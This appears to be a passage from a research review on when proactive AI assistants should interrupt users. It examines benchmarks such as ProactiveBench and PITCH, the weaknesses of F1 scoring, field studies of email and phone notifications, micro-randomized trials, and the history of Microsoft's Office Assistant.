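Researchers trained the earlier sensor models by asking office workers how busy they were or by having observers mark breakpoints in recordings. Since 2024, other researchers have tested whether language models can choose when to speak from a written log of what someone is doing. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with an agreed scoring method. Benchmarks make it easy to compare many models, but the scores depend on who decided when help was welcome, and in most of these benchmarks someone other than the user decided.

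### Events, labels and scores

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang et al., 2024) introduces ProactiveBench, a benchmark that covers coding, writing and daily life. Software recorded people's typing, mouse use, web pages and programs, and a language model turned the records into short descriptions of events, such as the user opening a file in a code editor. After each event, the assistant under test either proposes a task or stays silent. The test set has 233 events from 12 scenarios. The training set has 6,790 events, but language models generated them by simulating both the computer and its user.

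To find out when help was wanted, Lu and colleagues had nine language models propose tasks for each event and kept five of the proposals. Three annotators accepted or rejected each proposal, or rejected them all if the events implied no task that the user might hand over. An event counts as one where the user needed help if the annotators accepted at least one proposal. The researchers then trained a smaller language model, called a reward model, to imitate the annotators' verdicts and used it to judge every assistant. It agreed with the annotators on 92% of 120 held-out cases. GPT-4o, which did not have this training, was a poor judge and approved the assistant's proposal in all 30 cases that the annotators considered false alarms.

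The benchmark reports five scores:

- **Precision** is the share of proposals that the judge accepts.
- **False alarm** is the share that the judge rejects, so it is 100% minus precision.
- **Recall** measures how often the assistant responded to a need. The published figures imply that only silence counts as a miss, so an assistant that always speaks gets 100% whatever it proposes.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all events that the assistant handled correctly, including those where it was right to stay silent.
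- **F1** combines precision and recall, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Most comparisons use this one.

### How an assistant scores by always speaking

Suppose the user needs help at four of ten events, and any proposal at those four is acceptable. The last column adds up the losses, counting 1 for each false alarm and 0.6 for each instance of missed help, as in the earlier decision theory example.

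| Assistant | False alarms | Missed needs | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always speaks | 6 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 57% | 6 |
| Speaks four times, twice when needed | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.2 |
| Never speaks | 0 | 4 | – | 0% | 0% | 2.4 |

F1 ranks the three assistants in the opposite order from total loss. It gives no credit for staying silent at the right time, and it counts a false alarm as no worse than a missed need. Assigning different losses could change the ranking by total loss but wouldn't change F1.

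The models that Lu and colleagues tested behaved much like the first row. GPT-4o-mini had 100% recall, 35% precision and an F1 of 52%. Its accuracy was only 0.8 points above its precision, which implies that it stayed silent at about 1% of events. The researchers then fine-tuned two small open models, training them further on the benchmark's own data. One of these got the highest F1 in the study, 66.47%. By the same calculation, it stayed silent at fewer than 2% of events, so its higher score must have come almost entirely from proposing better tasks rather than from choosing better moments to speak.

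Two further experiments in the same study show how F1 can be misleading. GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 52% to 79% when it could make three proposals at once and the judge needed to accept only one. A real user would have been interrupted at least as often, with three times as much to read. When GPT-4o could revise its proposals after feedback from the reward model, it spoke less often. Its precision rose from 48% to 55% and its accuracy from 50% to 58%, but its F1 fell from 65% to 56%.

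### A small graph model as the trigger

An assistant that uses a language model to decide whether to speak has to run it even when the answer is no. The demonstration program that Lu and colleagues released checks every 15 seconds by default, or 240 times an hour. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, hand this decision to a much smaller model that works on a graph, a network of points (nodes) joined by links:

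1. Each event becomes a node, and so does each file, program, web address or search query it mentions. Links join an event to the things it involves and to the events before and after it. If a developer opens the same file at 10:02 and 10:09, both events link to one file node, whereas a written log would just mention the file twice.
2. Each node starts with a set of numbers that represent its text and type. For events, these also include the time since the previous event.
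3. In three rounds, each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. An event's numbers then reflect other events and files up to three links away.
4. One part of the model converts the current event's numbers into a trigger probability. In the same pass, another part scores the files and other items linked to the event by how relevant they look.
5. If the probability is below 0.5, nothing happens. Otherwise, the system sends the recent history and up to 20 of the top-scoring items to a language model, which writes the suggestion.

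This takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server and 14 on a laptop. Two language models that Liu and colleagues trained to answer only yes or no took 40 and 79 milliseconds on the server, and one that wrote out a task before deciding took almost four seconds. The graph model and its text encoder fit in about 220 megabytes of memory, so the monitoring can run on the user's computer. The activity log still has to go to the language model whenever the trigger fires.

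Liu and colleagues tested the trigger on ProactiveBench with 14 language models. F1 rose for all of them, by 16.7 points on average, from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 to 46.0 for the small model Qwen3-8B. The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out where the gain came from:

| Set-up | Mean F1 over 14 models |
|---|---|
| Language model alone, with the benchmark's usual prompt | 57.3 |
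| Language model alone, told to make short, concrete proposals | 61.3 |
| Graph trigger, but with randomly chosen files and other items | 65.4 |
| Graph's choice of items, with the language model called at every event | 70.7 |
| Full system | 74.0 |

Of the 16.7-point gain, only 3.2 points come from choosing when to call the language model. The other 13 or so come from telling the model which file or search to focus on and how to phrase a proposal. These changes are useful, but they improve the suggestions rather than their timing.

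Liu and colleagues report a cleaner test of the trigger in the paper's appendix. They took the existing suggestions of the two fine-tuned models from Lu and colleagues and deleted those made when the trigger probability was below 0.5. F1 rose by 1.4 points for one model and 0.9 for the other, while the number of calls fell by 25% and 21%. Since these models had made suggestions at nearly every event, users would have had roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer interruptions, which may matter more to them than the change in F1.

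The full system seems to have had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test. F1 rose by 5.4 points, mostly because recall went from 86% to 98%, while accuracy slipped from 72.5% to 72.4%. The graph model made Opus speak more often, both when it should have and when it should have stayed silent.

### What the labels leave out

The labels used to train the trigger limit how selective it can be. Liu and colleagues labelled a training event positive if the assistant in the released data had proposed a task at that point, which made 88% of the labels positive. In the test set, only about 24% of events required a suggestion. Silence was acceptable for about 51% of events, and annotators had rejected every suggestion for 14%.

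To compensate, Liu and colleagues gave the positive labels less weight in training, but the trigger still fired at about 81% of test events. The rate was 92% for events that mentioned a recognisable file, program or other item and 59% for the rest. At 240 checks an hour, the overall rate would produce almost 200 suggestions an hour unless something else limited them.

The trigger ranks events better than its firing rate suggests. Given one event that required a suggestion and one that didn't, it assigns the first a higher probability about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is the best result among the nine triggers tested. The figure is 64% when the second event is one at which every suggestion was unwelcome, so the trigger is weakest at recognising when it shouldn't make a suggestion.

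A more basic problem is that nobody was working when these suggestions arrived, so the studies have no data on resumption lag, errors on a primary task or annoyance. The annotators read a description of what somebody had done and judged whether a proposed task sounded useful, whereas BusyBody's labels, though noisy, came from the people it interrupted. An annotator would probably accept an offer to add error handling to a function whether the developer was halfway through a line or had just saved the file, because the description may not distinguish the two.

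### Simulated and real developers

Most of the training data in ProactiveBench comes from a simulated user, which may not pause or hesitate like a real one. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated records of developers' work. For three days, 1,246 experienced developers worked on their own companies' projects with an add-on that recorded 4.63 million operations in their code editors. A language model then generated a simulated record of the same length for each real one, using the developer's job, experience and main technologies.

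The simulated developers worked at an unnaturally even pace, with gaps between operations clustered around one second. Real developers work in bursts with pauses between them, so the gaps in the real records clustered around a tenth of a second and again around tens of seconds. Chen and colleagues' trigger, a five-second pause, would seldom fire for a simulated developer.

Real developers also worked less directly than simulated ones. About 40% of their operations were cursor movements or selections and 13% were switches between views, and they opened irrelevant files and undid their own edits. Simulated developers mostly went straight from one edit to the next, so a timing model trained on their data would have few examples of the hesitations that might show that someone is stuck.

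Li and colleagues turned the real records into a benchmark of 5,492 cases in which a model must predict what the developer is trying to do. In one case, a developer writes a function that retries failed requests and then opens several files that make requests. The correct answer is that the developer intends to use the new function in those files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best among models that saw only the activity record; its first guess was correct 13.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 6.6% on its own but 35.6% as part of an agent that could search the project's code. These agents used their tools an average of 23 times per prediction, so a good moment to speak might pass before the assistant finished its prediction.

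Training on simulated records alone made predictions worse. One small model, Qwen-3-8B, guessed correctly 2.5% of the time before training, 2.0% after training on simulated records and 5.8% after training on real ones. Training on simulated records first and real ones second gave the best result, 7.6%, and two other models showed the same pattern. Simulated data seems to help when a model trains on it before real data, but not when it replaces real data.

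This benchmark tests what help to offer rather than when to offer it. Each case comes from a stretch of work in which a language model or a human expert had identified an intention, so silence is never the right answer. The low scores still matter for timing, because an assistant that guesses right 36% of the time falls below the earlier threshold of 62.5% and should usually stay silent, unless it can tell which guesses are likely to be right.

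### Asking the people in the conversation

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates timing from content more cleanly. Its benchmark, PITCH, keeps the message fixed and tests only where in a group chat it belongs. The 89 participants, mostly from universities, chatted by text in groups of two to four for 15 to 25 minutes, discussing a research topic or planning a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote factual messages that could have helped, such as the price of a bus fare. Each group member then marked the best turn for each message and the range of acceptable turns, or said that it should not appear at all.

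Participants made 1,091 judgements of 384 messages from 35 conversations. All members of a group chose the same best turn for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everyone found acceptable. After seeing one another's choices, participants kept their original best turn in 85% of the judgements they revisited. Some disagreements had a clear reason. For example, a message suggesting a snack would have fitted both when food first came up and when it came up again much later. Wang and colleagues kept all the answers instead of averaging them, because an average could fall at a turn that nobody wanted.

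The evaluation covered 15 language models, most of them both with and without extra reasoning. In the realistic version, the model saw the chat one turn at a time and had to decide at each turn whether to post the message, and it could not take back its first "yes".

| Who placed the message | Matched someone's best turn | Within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% |
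| Models that could see five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models that could see the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| People from outside the group, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models' mistakes were almost all messages sent too early. When they saw one turn at a time, 46.4% of their messages came before everyone's acceptable range and 1.0% came after it. This set-up makes early messages likely because each turn is another chance to speak too soon. Suppose the acceptable range begins at turn 23, and a model has only a 3% chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each earlier turn. The chance that it speaks before turn 23 is 1 − 0.97²², or 49%. A deployed assistant that checks after every message would have the same problem, so it needs a very low error rate at each check or a reason to hold back.

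The models seldom considered waiting for a better moment to speak. Wang and colleagues used another language model to classify 4,349 of the models' written explanations for their decisions. When a model chose to speak, it argued in 92.8% of explanations that the message fitted the current topic, and considered in 0.14% whether a later turn might be better. In terms of the theory, the models compared speaking now with never speaking. The yes-or-no question may have encouraged this comparison, but the researchers didn't test other wordings.

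The human outsiders' lead over the average model could be due to chance, because they made only 192 placements, which gives a margin of error of about six points either way. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, did better than the outsiders, matching a best turn 32.8% of the time. People also found the task hard and were too early 39.7% of the time.

PITCH has the best labels of these benchmarks because they come from the people who would have received the messages. But participants made their choices with the whole chat in front of them, and a message posted live might have changed what followed. They also wrote the messages to be useful, and ruled out a message in only 44 of the 1,091 judgements. The benchmark therefore tests when to speak much better than whether to speak. The results also may not apply to people working alone, because a message in a shared chat doesn't take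 anyone away from an unfinished task such as writing code.

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers whether to speak, but its labels are weaker. The benchmark has 3,244 points in group discussions at which an assistant should either step in or stay silent. Language models assigned the first labels, and people reviewed 694 cases that were ambiguous or in dispute. Half the points in the benchmark call for an intervention, which is probably a far higher share than in ordinary discussions, so an assistant that did well on it could still speak too often in practice.

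A range of acceptable turns is also a better target than a single moment for other kinds of help. *FLUID* (2026), which is about guiding people through tasks, uses a window that opens at the first sign of need, or when the user stops talking, and closes when the advice is no longer useful. Advice earns a score that depends on when it comes within the window, and nothing if it falls outside. A study with human participants tested these windows separately from the content of the advice. But the score averages only over moments when help was needed, so on its own it wouldn't penalise an assistant for unnecessary remarks.

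### Is there anything to train on?

In *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a 2026 survey of always-on assistants, Tao An argues that evaluation is what holds the field back. In mobile health, researchers randomize whether a phone sends a suggestion at each of many moments and compare what people do next, so a system can learn over time which moments work. General assistance has no equivalent validated, agreed-upon outcome, so reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, has no trustworthy result to reward.

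ProactiveBench supplies a reward, but Lu and colleagues checked it only against annotators' opinions of proposed tasks. Liu and colleagues scored their trigger with the same reward model, so their gains depend on the same opinions. PITCH comes closer to measuring whether a message helps, since its labels could reward a model for posting when the recipients would have wanted the message. But those labels record a preference in hindsight and don't show whether the message improved the discussion.

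People have trained models despite the lack of a validated outcome. *ProActor* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to time a scheduling assistant's actions, with an automated method marking the windows in which it should act. Training can make such a model better at acting inside those windows, but whether this benefits users depends on whether the windows are right.

An also describes two bodies of research that have developed almost without citing each other. From 1999 to 2017, researchers carefully studied the harm interruptions cause but had no assistant that could do much. Capable assistants have existed since 2024, but their makers have addressed this harm only piecemeal. The newest papers, however, cite the older work. Liu and colleagues mention Adamczyk and Bailey, and Wang and colleagues begin from Horvitz's calculation, but neither paper includes a penalty for interrupting in its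 scores. Fu and colleagues include one in their decision rule, but they chose its size themselves.

The argument seems too pessimistic for narrower kinds of work. Chen and colleagues counted how many tests students' code passed, and a code editor could record resumption lag without questioning users. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), who study help with step-by-step tasks, likewise call for metrics that fit the application. For bug reports, the reward might be time saved minus time lost. If one report in five saves ten minutes and every report takes up 30 seconds, the average report saves a net minute and a half. To estimate the time saved, researchers would have to withhold some reports at random, as Tang and colleagues suggested. This measure would still leave out annoyance, which might determine whether people keep the assistant switched on.

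An proposes a benchmark with an explicit penalty for each interruption, and runs its metrics on 131.5 hours of labels created for the purpose. The metrics distinguished between several simple policies for when to speak. Testing whether they rank assistants as users would will require letting those assistants interrupt people at work.

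## Field studies of email and phone notifications

Field studies have found that people often take many minutes to return to what they were doing after an email or phone notification, mainly because they do other things first. Many people want to keep notifications that they know distract them. There is some evidence that people are poor at predicting when they will be free.

### Why returning takes minutes

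In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer use of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. Their software recorded which windows people used and when email and chat alerts arrived. If someone switched to the email program within 15 seconds of an alert, the researchers treated the alert as the cause. People switched this quickly after 41% of email alerts.

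After switching, people took an average of 9 minutes 33 seconds to return to any of the programs they had left. When they had responded to an alert immediately, they took another 16 minutes 33 seconds to resume what they had been doing, for a total of about 26 minutes. The researchers counted people as having resumed once they spent more than 15 seconds in the original program. In Iqbal and Bailey's laboratory experiment, the resumption lag was between two and seven seconds.

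The laboratory and field studies timed different things. Laboratory participants had one task to return to, and timing stopped at their first useful keystroke. The employees in the field study had many tasks, and an alert often started what Iqbal and Horvitz call a chain of diversions. For example, employees opened 3.66 emails a minute during a diversion, compared with 0.53 before the alert.

Suppose a developer leaves a half-written function to answer an email, reviews the document it mentions, and then gets a coffee. They reopen the function after 25 minutes and take six seconds to find their place. An experiment would record the six seconds it took to resume, while a field study would record the 25 minutes away from the function. The 25 minutes overstates the time lost, because reviewing the document was also work.

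It is also unclear how much of the delay the alerts caused. Some people switched to email only several minutes after an alert, and Iqbal and Horvitz interpret these switches as mostly the person's own decision. These people took almost as long to resume their task (15 minutes 50 seconds) as those who switched immediately. If people stay away about as long even when they choose when to leave a task, better timing may do little to bring them back sooner.

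Keeping the task in view might help more. People took significantly longer to return to windows that were less than a quarter visible than to windows that were more than three-quarters visible. This correlation may not be causal, since people may leave a window uncovered because they mean to return to it soon. But it suggests that an assistant should avoid covering the code, no matter when it interrupts.

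The logs also support the idea that a brief warning helps. People finished paragraphs at a rate of 12.8 a minute between an email alert and an immediate response, compared with 0.78 a minute during ordinary work. They seem to have used that second or two to reach a stopping point.

### The 23-minute figure

Many articles claim that people need about 23 minutes to get back to work after an interruption. For example, Quartz's *Neuroscientists say multitasking literally drains the energy reserves of your brain* (2016) reports that it "typically" takes 23 minutes and 15 seconds. The number comes from Gloria Mark, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who gave it in a Gallup interview and in the slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008). Mark's team had followed 36 office workers for about three days each and timed their activities to the second.

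The earlier *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports similar results for 24 people and describes the method in more detail.

| | Mark and colleagues (2005) | Mark (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 24 | 36 |
| Interrupted work resumed the same day | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| Average time until they resumed it | 25 min 26 s | 23 min 15 s |
| Other projects they worked on first | 2.26 | 1.92 |

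The figure measures how long people took to return to a project, including whatever they did in the meantime, so it doesn't measure how long they needed to recover their concentration. It excludes projects they didn't return to that day and includes interruptions they started themselves, which made up 44% of interruptions in the larger study.

The average of about 25 minutes in the 2005 study is also not a typical time. The standard deviation was 54 minutes 48 seconds, more than twice the average, so a few very long absences probably raised the average a great deal. For example, if someone returned after 7 minutes nine times and after 3 hours 10 minutes once, the average would be 25 minutes and the standard deviation 55 minutes, almost exactly the published figures.

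Multiplying the average by the number of interruptions gives absurd results. With 20 interruptions a day, the loss would be 7 hours 45 minutes, nearly the whole working day.

The figure does not appear in Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, though writers often credit it to that paper. The paper describes a laboratory experiment in which 48 people answered emails while playing the part of a personnel manager. Not counting the time spent on interruptions, they finished faster when a supervisor kept interrupting them (about 20.5 minutes) than when nobody did (22.8 minutes). When interrupted, they wrote slightly shorter emails and made no more errors, but they rated their stress at about 9.3 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions.

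The same experiment also tested whether it matters if an interruption is about the current task. Office workers in the 2005 study had described interruptions about their current project as helpful and others as disruptive. But in the experiment, related questions about personnel matters were as stressful as unrelated ones about things such as hot dogs for the company party, and people took about the same time to finish. This result may not apply to messages that help with the task, such as an assistant's report of a real bug in the code, because the supervisor's questions didn't help anyone answer the emails.

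### Switching email alerts off

If alerts cause long diversions, one solution is to turn them off. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked 20 Microsoft employees to use Outlook normally for a week, then with notifications off for a second week.

In the first week, people received about three email notifications an hour. Four of the 20 people never opened Outlook within a minute of a notification. The other 16 did so after 26% of notifications and stayed in Outlook for 75 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds when they opened it unprompted. For the remaining notifications, seeing the sender and subject was often enough to decide that the email could wait.

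Without notifications, the group opened Outlook 19.3 times an hour, down from 21.9, but the difference was not significant. The share of time they spent in it also hardly changed. But twelve people opened Outlook an average of 41% less often, and eight opened it an average of 131% more often.

Iqbal and Horvitz suggest that some people could concentrate better without alerts, while others interrupted themselves to check for new email. This is plausible, and in a survey afterwards, seven people thought they had checked more and six thought they had checked less. But sorting people by whether their rate of checking rose or fell will produce these two groups even if everyone's use of email just varies from week to week. The significance tests on the two groups are therefore weak evidence. A control group that kept its alerts for both weeks would have shown how much variation is normal.

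Seventeen of the 18 people who answered the survey wanted their notifications back. One said they were more productive without them but liked keeping up with new email. Another had gone several hours without reading email and fallen behind in replying to colleagues abroad. However, the researchers recruited only people who already had notifications on, which excluded anyone who had found them annoying enough to turn off.

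### Choosing times in advance

A user-set schedule might avoid both the distraction of alerts and the need to keep checking, if people can predict when they will be free. Fischer (2011), in *Understanding Receptivity to Interruptions in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this with 11 co-workers at PARC, a research centre in California. Each chose three times of day when they expected to be receptive to messages. For ten working days, they were scheduled to get three text messages at those times and three at other times. Half the messages were about topics they had said interested them, such as a favourite kind of news, and half were about topics that didn't. They replied by rating their gut reaction from 1 to 7.

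| Average gut reaction | Chosen time | Other time |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting topic | 3.85 | 4.21 |
| Uninteresting topic | 2.85 | 2.84 |

The topic had a large effect, but choosing the time had no significant effect. People didn't even rate the times they had chosen as better. One person said they had expected not to be too engaged in anything at those times, but usually were.

The experiment had only 11 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also answered only 65% of the messages, and the ones they ignored may have been the worst timed. They chose their times once for the whole two weeks, whereas a developer who picks 4 p.m. while planning that morning already knows about the afternoon's meetings. Timing may also matter less for a text message, which can wait, than for a window that covers the screen. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people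 will choose good times for themselves.

### Postponing notifications

People can also decide when to deal with a notification after it has arrived. For *Snooze! Investigating the User-Defined Deferral of Mobile Notifications* (2018), Weber, Voit and colleagues released an Android app that lets people postpone notifications. Over a year, 295 people used the app for at least two days. Excluding the day they installed it, 129 of them postponed a total of 1,191 notifications.

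Of these, 79% came back on the same day and 17% on the next. The median time between a notification's first appearance and its return was 4 hours 34 minutes, far longer than the few minutes that Oasis or a bounded deferral system would hold a message. Another 16 people used the app for a week and then explained some of their reasons in interviews. They put off personal messages until after work, or waited until they could read something on a larger screen. One had to ask his wife before accepting an invitation. These people were waiting until they could deal with the message, which may be long after the next breakpoint.

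People postponed 39% of the 1,191 notifications more than once, and one notification 18 times. They may have misjudged when they would be free, as Fischer's participants seem to have. But over half of these notifications came from calendars and reminder apps, and some people may have postponed them to keep a task in mind. In the week-long study, people postponed only 4 of 109 notifications more than once.

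A postponed notification interrupts the person twice, once when it arrives and again when it returns. Some participants also found that postponing a short message took as long as answering it. The year-long figures come from people who chose to download a notification app, and more than half of them postponed nothing after the first day. The figures show how long interested users want to postpone notifications, but they aren't evidence that most people would use a snooze button on an AI assistant.

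### Delivering notifications in batches

Batching notifications replaces many scattered interruptions with a few predictable ones. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 237 people to receive phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Participants described each day in a survey.

People who received their notifications in three batches a day reported being more attentive and productive, in a better mood and less stressed than those who received them as usual. People who received none got few of these benefits and reported more anxiety and fear of missing out, which fits what Iqbal and Horvitz's participants said about losing their email alerts. These results suggest that reducing the number of interruptions isn't all that matters.

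The researchers assigned people at random, so self-selection can't explain the differences between the groups. But participants knew how their notifications were arriving, and someone who has just started using an app meant to reduce distraction may expect to feel less distracted. In a post about the study, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, the researchers acknowledge that they didn't collect objective measures of learning. The experiment changed both the number and the timing of interruptions, so it doesn't show whether the three delivery times were good ones.

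A coding assistant could easily batch style suggestions or ideas for refactoring, but it would still need a rule for urgent warnings.

### Detecting openings on the phone

Phones can also look for good moments automatically. In *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity as Indicators of Opportune Moments*, Fischer, Greenhalgh and Benford (2011) tested notifications triggered by the end of a phone call or the opening of a new text message. They reasoned that people who had just finished using the phone would be at a breakpoint. For two weeks, 20 people received notifications either after these events or at random times. Each notification led to a task that took less than a minute, such as taking a photo or typing what they were doing.

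| When the notification arrived | Median time to open it | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 36 seconds | 65.7% |
| After reading a text | 19 seconds | 74.3% |
| After a phone call | 10 seconds | 71.5% |

The trigger worked by these measures, but people didn't rate its timing any better than random timing. Some had been about to make another call or had been exchanging texts, and one compared the notification to being poked by a little child.

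People probably responded faster because they already had the phone in hand. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the trigger may benefit the sender more than the recipient. Similarly, an assistant that speaks whenever a developer opens its panel might have a high engagement rate because the developer is already looking there, even if they opened the panel to do something else.

Tadashi Okoshi and colleagues developed Attelia, a learned timing model for phones. It detects breakpoints from the way someone uses apps, and later versions also use a smartwatch to detect changes in physical activity. Okoshi and colleagues reported in 2015 that, in a 16-day field test with 30 people, notifications at detected breakpoints caused 33% less cognitive load, by participants' own ratings, than notifications at random times.

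They then tested breakpoint detection in Yahoo! Japan's Android app for three weeks, with more than 680,000 users. *Attention and Engagement-Awareness in the Wild* (2017) reports that waiting for a suitable moment cut users' response time by 49.7%, compared with sending notifications immediately. Weber and colleagues, who review this work, add that clicks kept rising during the study and that users were more engaged.

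The large deployment is strong evidence that software in a real product can find moments when people respond quickly, without anyone labelling their day, but weaker evidence that people benefited. People can respond faster without finding the timing any better, as happened in Fischer and colleagues' experiment. As with Oasis, a faster response also doesn't mean that they got the message sooner. And a news company gains from every click, even from readers who may later wish they hadn't opened a story at work. The smaller test did ask people about mental effort, so its result is better evidence on whether good timing makes notifications less of a burden.

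### Micro-randomized trials

Tang and colleagues' proposal, to vary at random whether an assistant intervenes, already has a counterpart in mobile health. It is called a micro-randomized trial and works like this:

1. The researchers choose decision points at which the phone could send a prompt, such as five times a day.
2. At each decision point, the phone checks whether the person is available. It might rule out anyone who is driving, for example.
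3. If the person is available, the phone decides at random, with a known probability, whether to send the prompt.
4. It then measures a near-term outcome that the prompt is supposed to change.
5. The researchers compare the average outcome after a prompt with the average outcome after no prompt.

A micro-randomized trial randomly assigns each person at every decision point, rather than once as in an ordinary randomized trial. Researchers can therefore compare the same person's behaviour with and without a prompt, and see whether the prompt's effect changes over time.

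*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports one such trial, which tested HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. For six weeks, 44 adults could receive suggestions at five times a day that they had chosen, giving up to 9,240 decision points (44 people × 42 days × 5 times a day). At each one, the app suggested taking a walk, suggested breaking up a period of sitting, or sent nothing. It tailored the suggestions to circumstances such as the weather and the person's location. The outcome was the number of steps the person took in the 30 minutes after each decision point.

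Without a suggestion, people took 253 steps on average. A suggestion added 35 steps, or 14%, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, a significant increase of 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the trial, a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66%, but the effect shrank steeply as the weeks went by.

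The decline is a reason to be cautious about the other studies in this section, since most lasted two weeks or less. If the HeartSteps trial had ended after a few days, the suggestions would have looked several times as effective as they were over six weeks. Proactive assistants could easily have the same novelty effect, since people may open the first few suggestions just to find out what the assistant can do.

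In *Designing for the Moment*, Hassanzadeh, Haag and colleagues (2026) sent 22 people prompts for one-minute health activities, such as stretching, for 14 days. Participants reported completing 82.5% of the activities, but without a comparison to moments with no prompt, we can't tell how many they would have done anyway. Even these short prompts sometimes felt disruptive, for example when people had no room to move or were concentrating on something else.

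A micro-randomized trial can only show effects on the outcomes it measures. The HeartSteps trial used thirty-minute step counts, which don't show whether people walked less later in the day or whether the suggestions annoyed them. It tested whether to send a suggestion but didn't compare different times for sending the same one. If suggestions worked better in the evening, the reason could be that people were less busy then or that the evening suggestions were easier to follow.

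Researchers could test timing directly by having a coding assistant randomly choose between reporting a bug immediately and waiting for the next breakpoint in the developer's work. They could compare how long the developer took to fix the bug and to return to the primary task, measuring both times from when the assistant found the bug so that the wait was included. They would have to limit the trial to bugs that could safely wait. If developers lose interest after too many reports, as in Steyvers's model, the result would also depend on how often the assistant interrupted.

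## Product failures: Office Assistant, hospital alerts and consumer assistants

People may reject a proactive product because it interrupts at bad moments, sends useless messages, sends too many messages, or has an off switch they can't find. Microsoft's Office Assistant, hospital drug warnings and the consumer assistants of 2026 provide examples of all four problems, and timing is seldom the clearest one. Reports on individual products can show how products fail but not how common the failures are, since people rarely write about software that doesn't bother them. Nor can they show whether better timing would have saved a product.

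### What Lumiere inferred about users

Office 97 shipped with the Office Assistant, an animated character that was by default a paperclip known as Clippy. The assistant grew partly out of Lumiere, a research prototype for Excel that Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) describe in *The Lumiere Project*.

The researchers began with a study in which people worked in Excel while experts in another room watched their screens and typed advice. The users thought the advice came from an experimental help system. The experts could often work out what someone was trying to do, but they were seldom certain. Bad advice misled users, who took it seriously and began experimenting with whatever features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed correctly and sent more advice along the same lines. With practice, the experts became more cautious and phrased their advice conditionally, saying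 what it would help someone do. A product team that counts how often people follow its suggestions could likewise mistake bad suggestions for good ones.

Lumiere replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how likely different causes are, given the observed evidence. The evidence included a pause after a burst of activity, a search through several menus, and an action the user immediately undid. Lumiere combined this evidence with a profile of the user's skills to estimate what they wanted to do and whether they wanted help.

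An illustration with invented numbers shows why the profile matters. Suppose a beginner wants help 20% of the time. When they do, there is a 50% chance that they pause and search the menus, and when they don't, a 10% chance. If they pause and search, the probability that they want help is

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 56%

Now suppose an experienced user often browses the menus while thinking, so the 10% becomes 30%. The same behaviour implies only a 29% chance that they want help. With the thresholds from the earlier appointment example, the assistant should ask the beginner whether they want help and leave the experienced user alone.

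Lumiere could offer help unprompted when this probability passed a threshold, and users could adjust the threshold themselves.

### What Microsoft shipped

Office 97 used the probabilistic models mainly when people asked for help. The models ranked help topics using the words of a typed question or, if there was no question, the user's recent actions. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues report that the product left out the lasting profile of the user's skills, much of the analysis of how actions fit together over time, and the calculation of whether unrequested help was worth offering.

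Simpler fixed rules triggered the tips instead. Horvitz later wrote on a web page about the project that the researchers had worried these tips would distract people. They had demonstrated windows that users could ignore without having to close them, and had hoped later versions would use the probabilistic approach.

The best-known rule fired in Word when someone typed a greeting such as "Dear Ms Lee" and pressed Enter. The paperclip then displayed the message "It looks like you're writing a letter" and offered help. The timing was not obviously bad, because the writer had finished the greeting and hadn't started the first paragraph. The writer might have had an opening sentence in mind, but layout help is more useful at the start of a letter than at the end, so waiting for the next breakpoint would have made it less useful.

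The offer was a poor one for people who already knew how to write a letter, and worse if they had refused it before. Suppose Word had started with even odds that a new user wanted the help, then estimated the probability as

(offers accepted + 1) / (offers made + 2)

After one refusal, the estimate would be 1/3, or 33%, which is below the 37.5% needed to make a question worthwhile in the appointment example. Keeping a count of refusals could therefore have stopped many of the repeated offers without a model of attention.

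Users also disliked the character itself. *Why People Hate the Paperclip* (Swartz, 2003), a Stanford thesis based on interviews and experiments, found that an agent's appearance, manners and label could all affect how people responded to it. Waiting for a breakpoint would not have changed any of these. The controls made matters worse. In Office 97, the Assistant could reappear after people closed it, and a common way to remove it was to rename the folder that held the characters. Office 2000 added a setting that switched it off.

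Microsoft withdrew the Assistant in stages. Office XP (2001) hid it by default, Office 2003 installed it only if the user chose to, and Office 2007 dropped it. In a 2001 press release, *Farewell Clippy*, Microsoft said Office XP was so easy to use that nobody needed the character. The release is good evidence of what changed, but it was part of a joking advertising campaign and is poor evidence of Microsoft's reasons.

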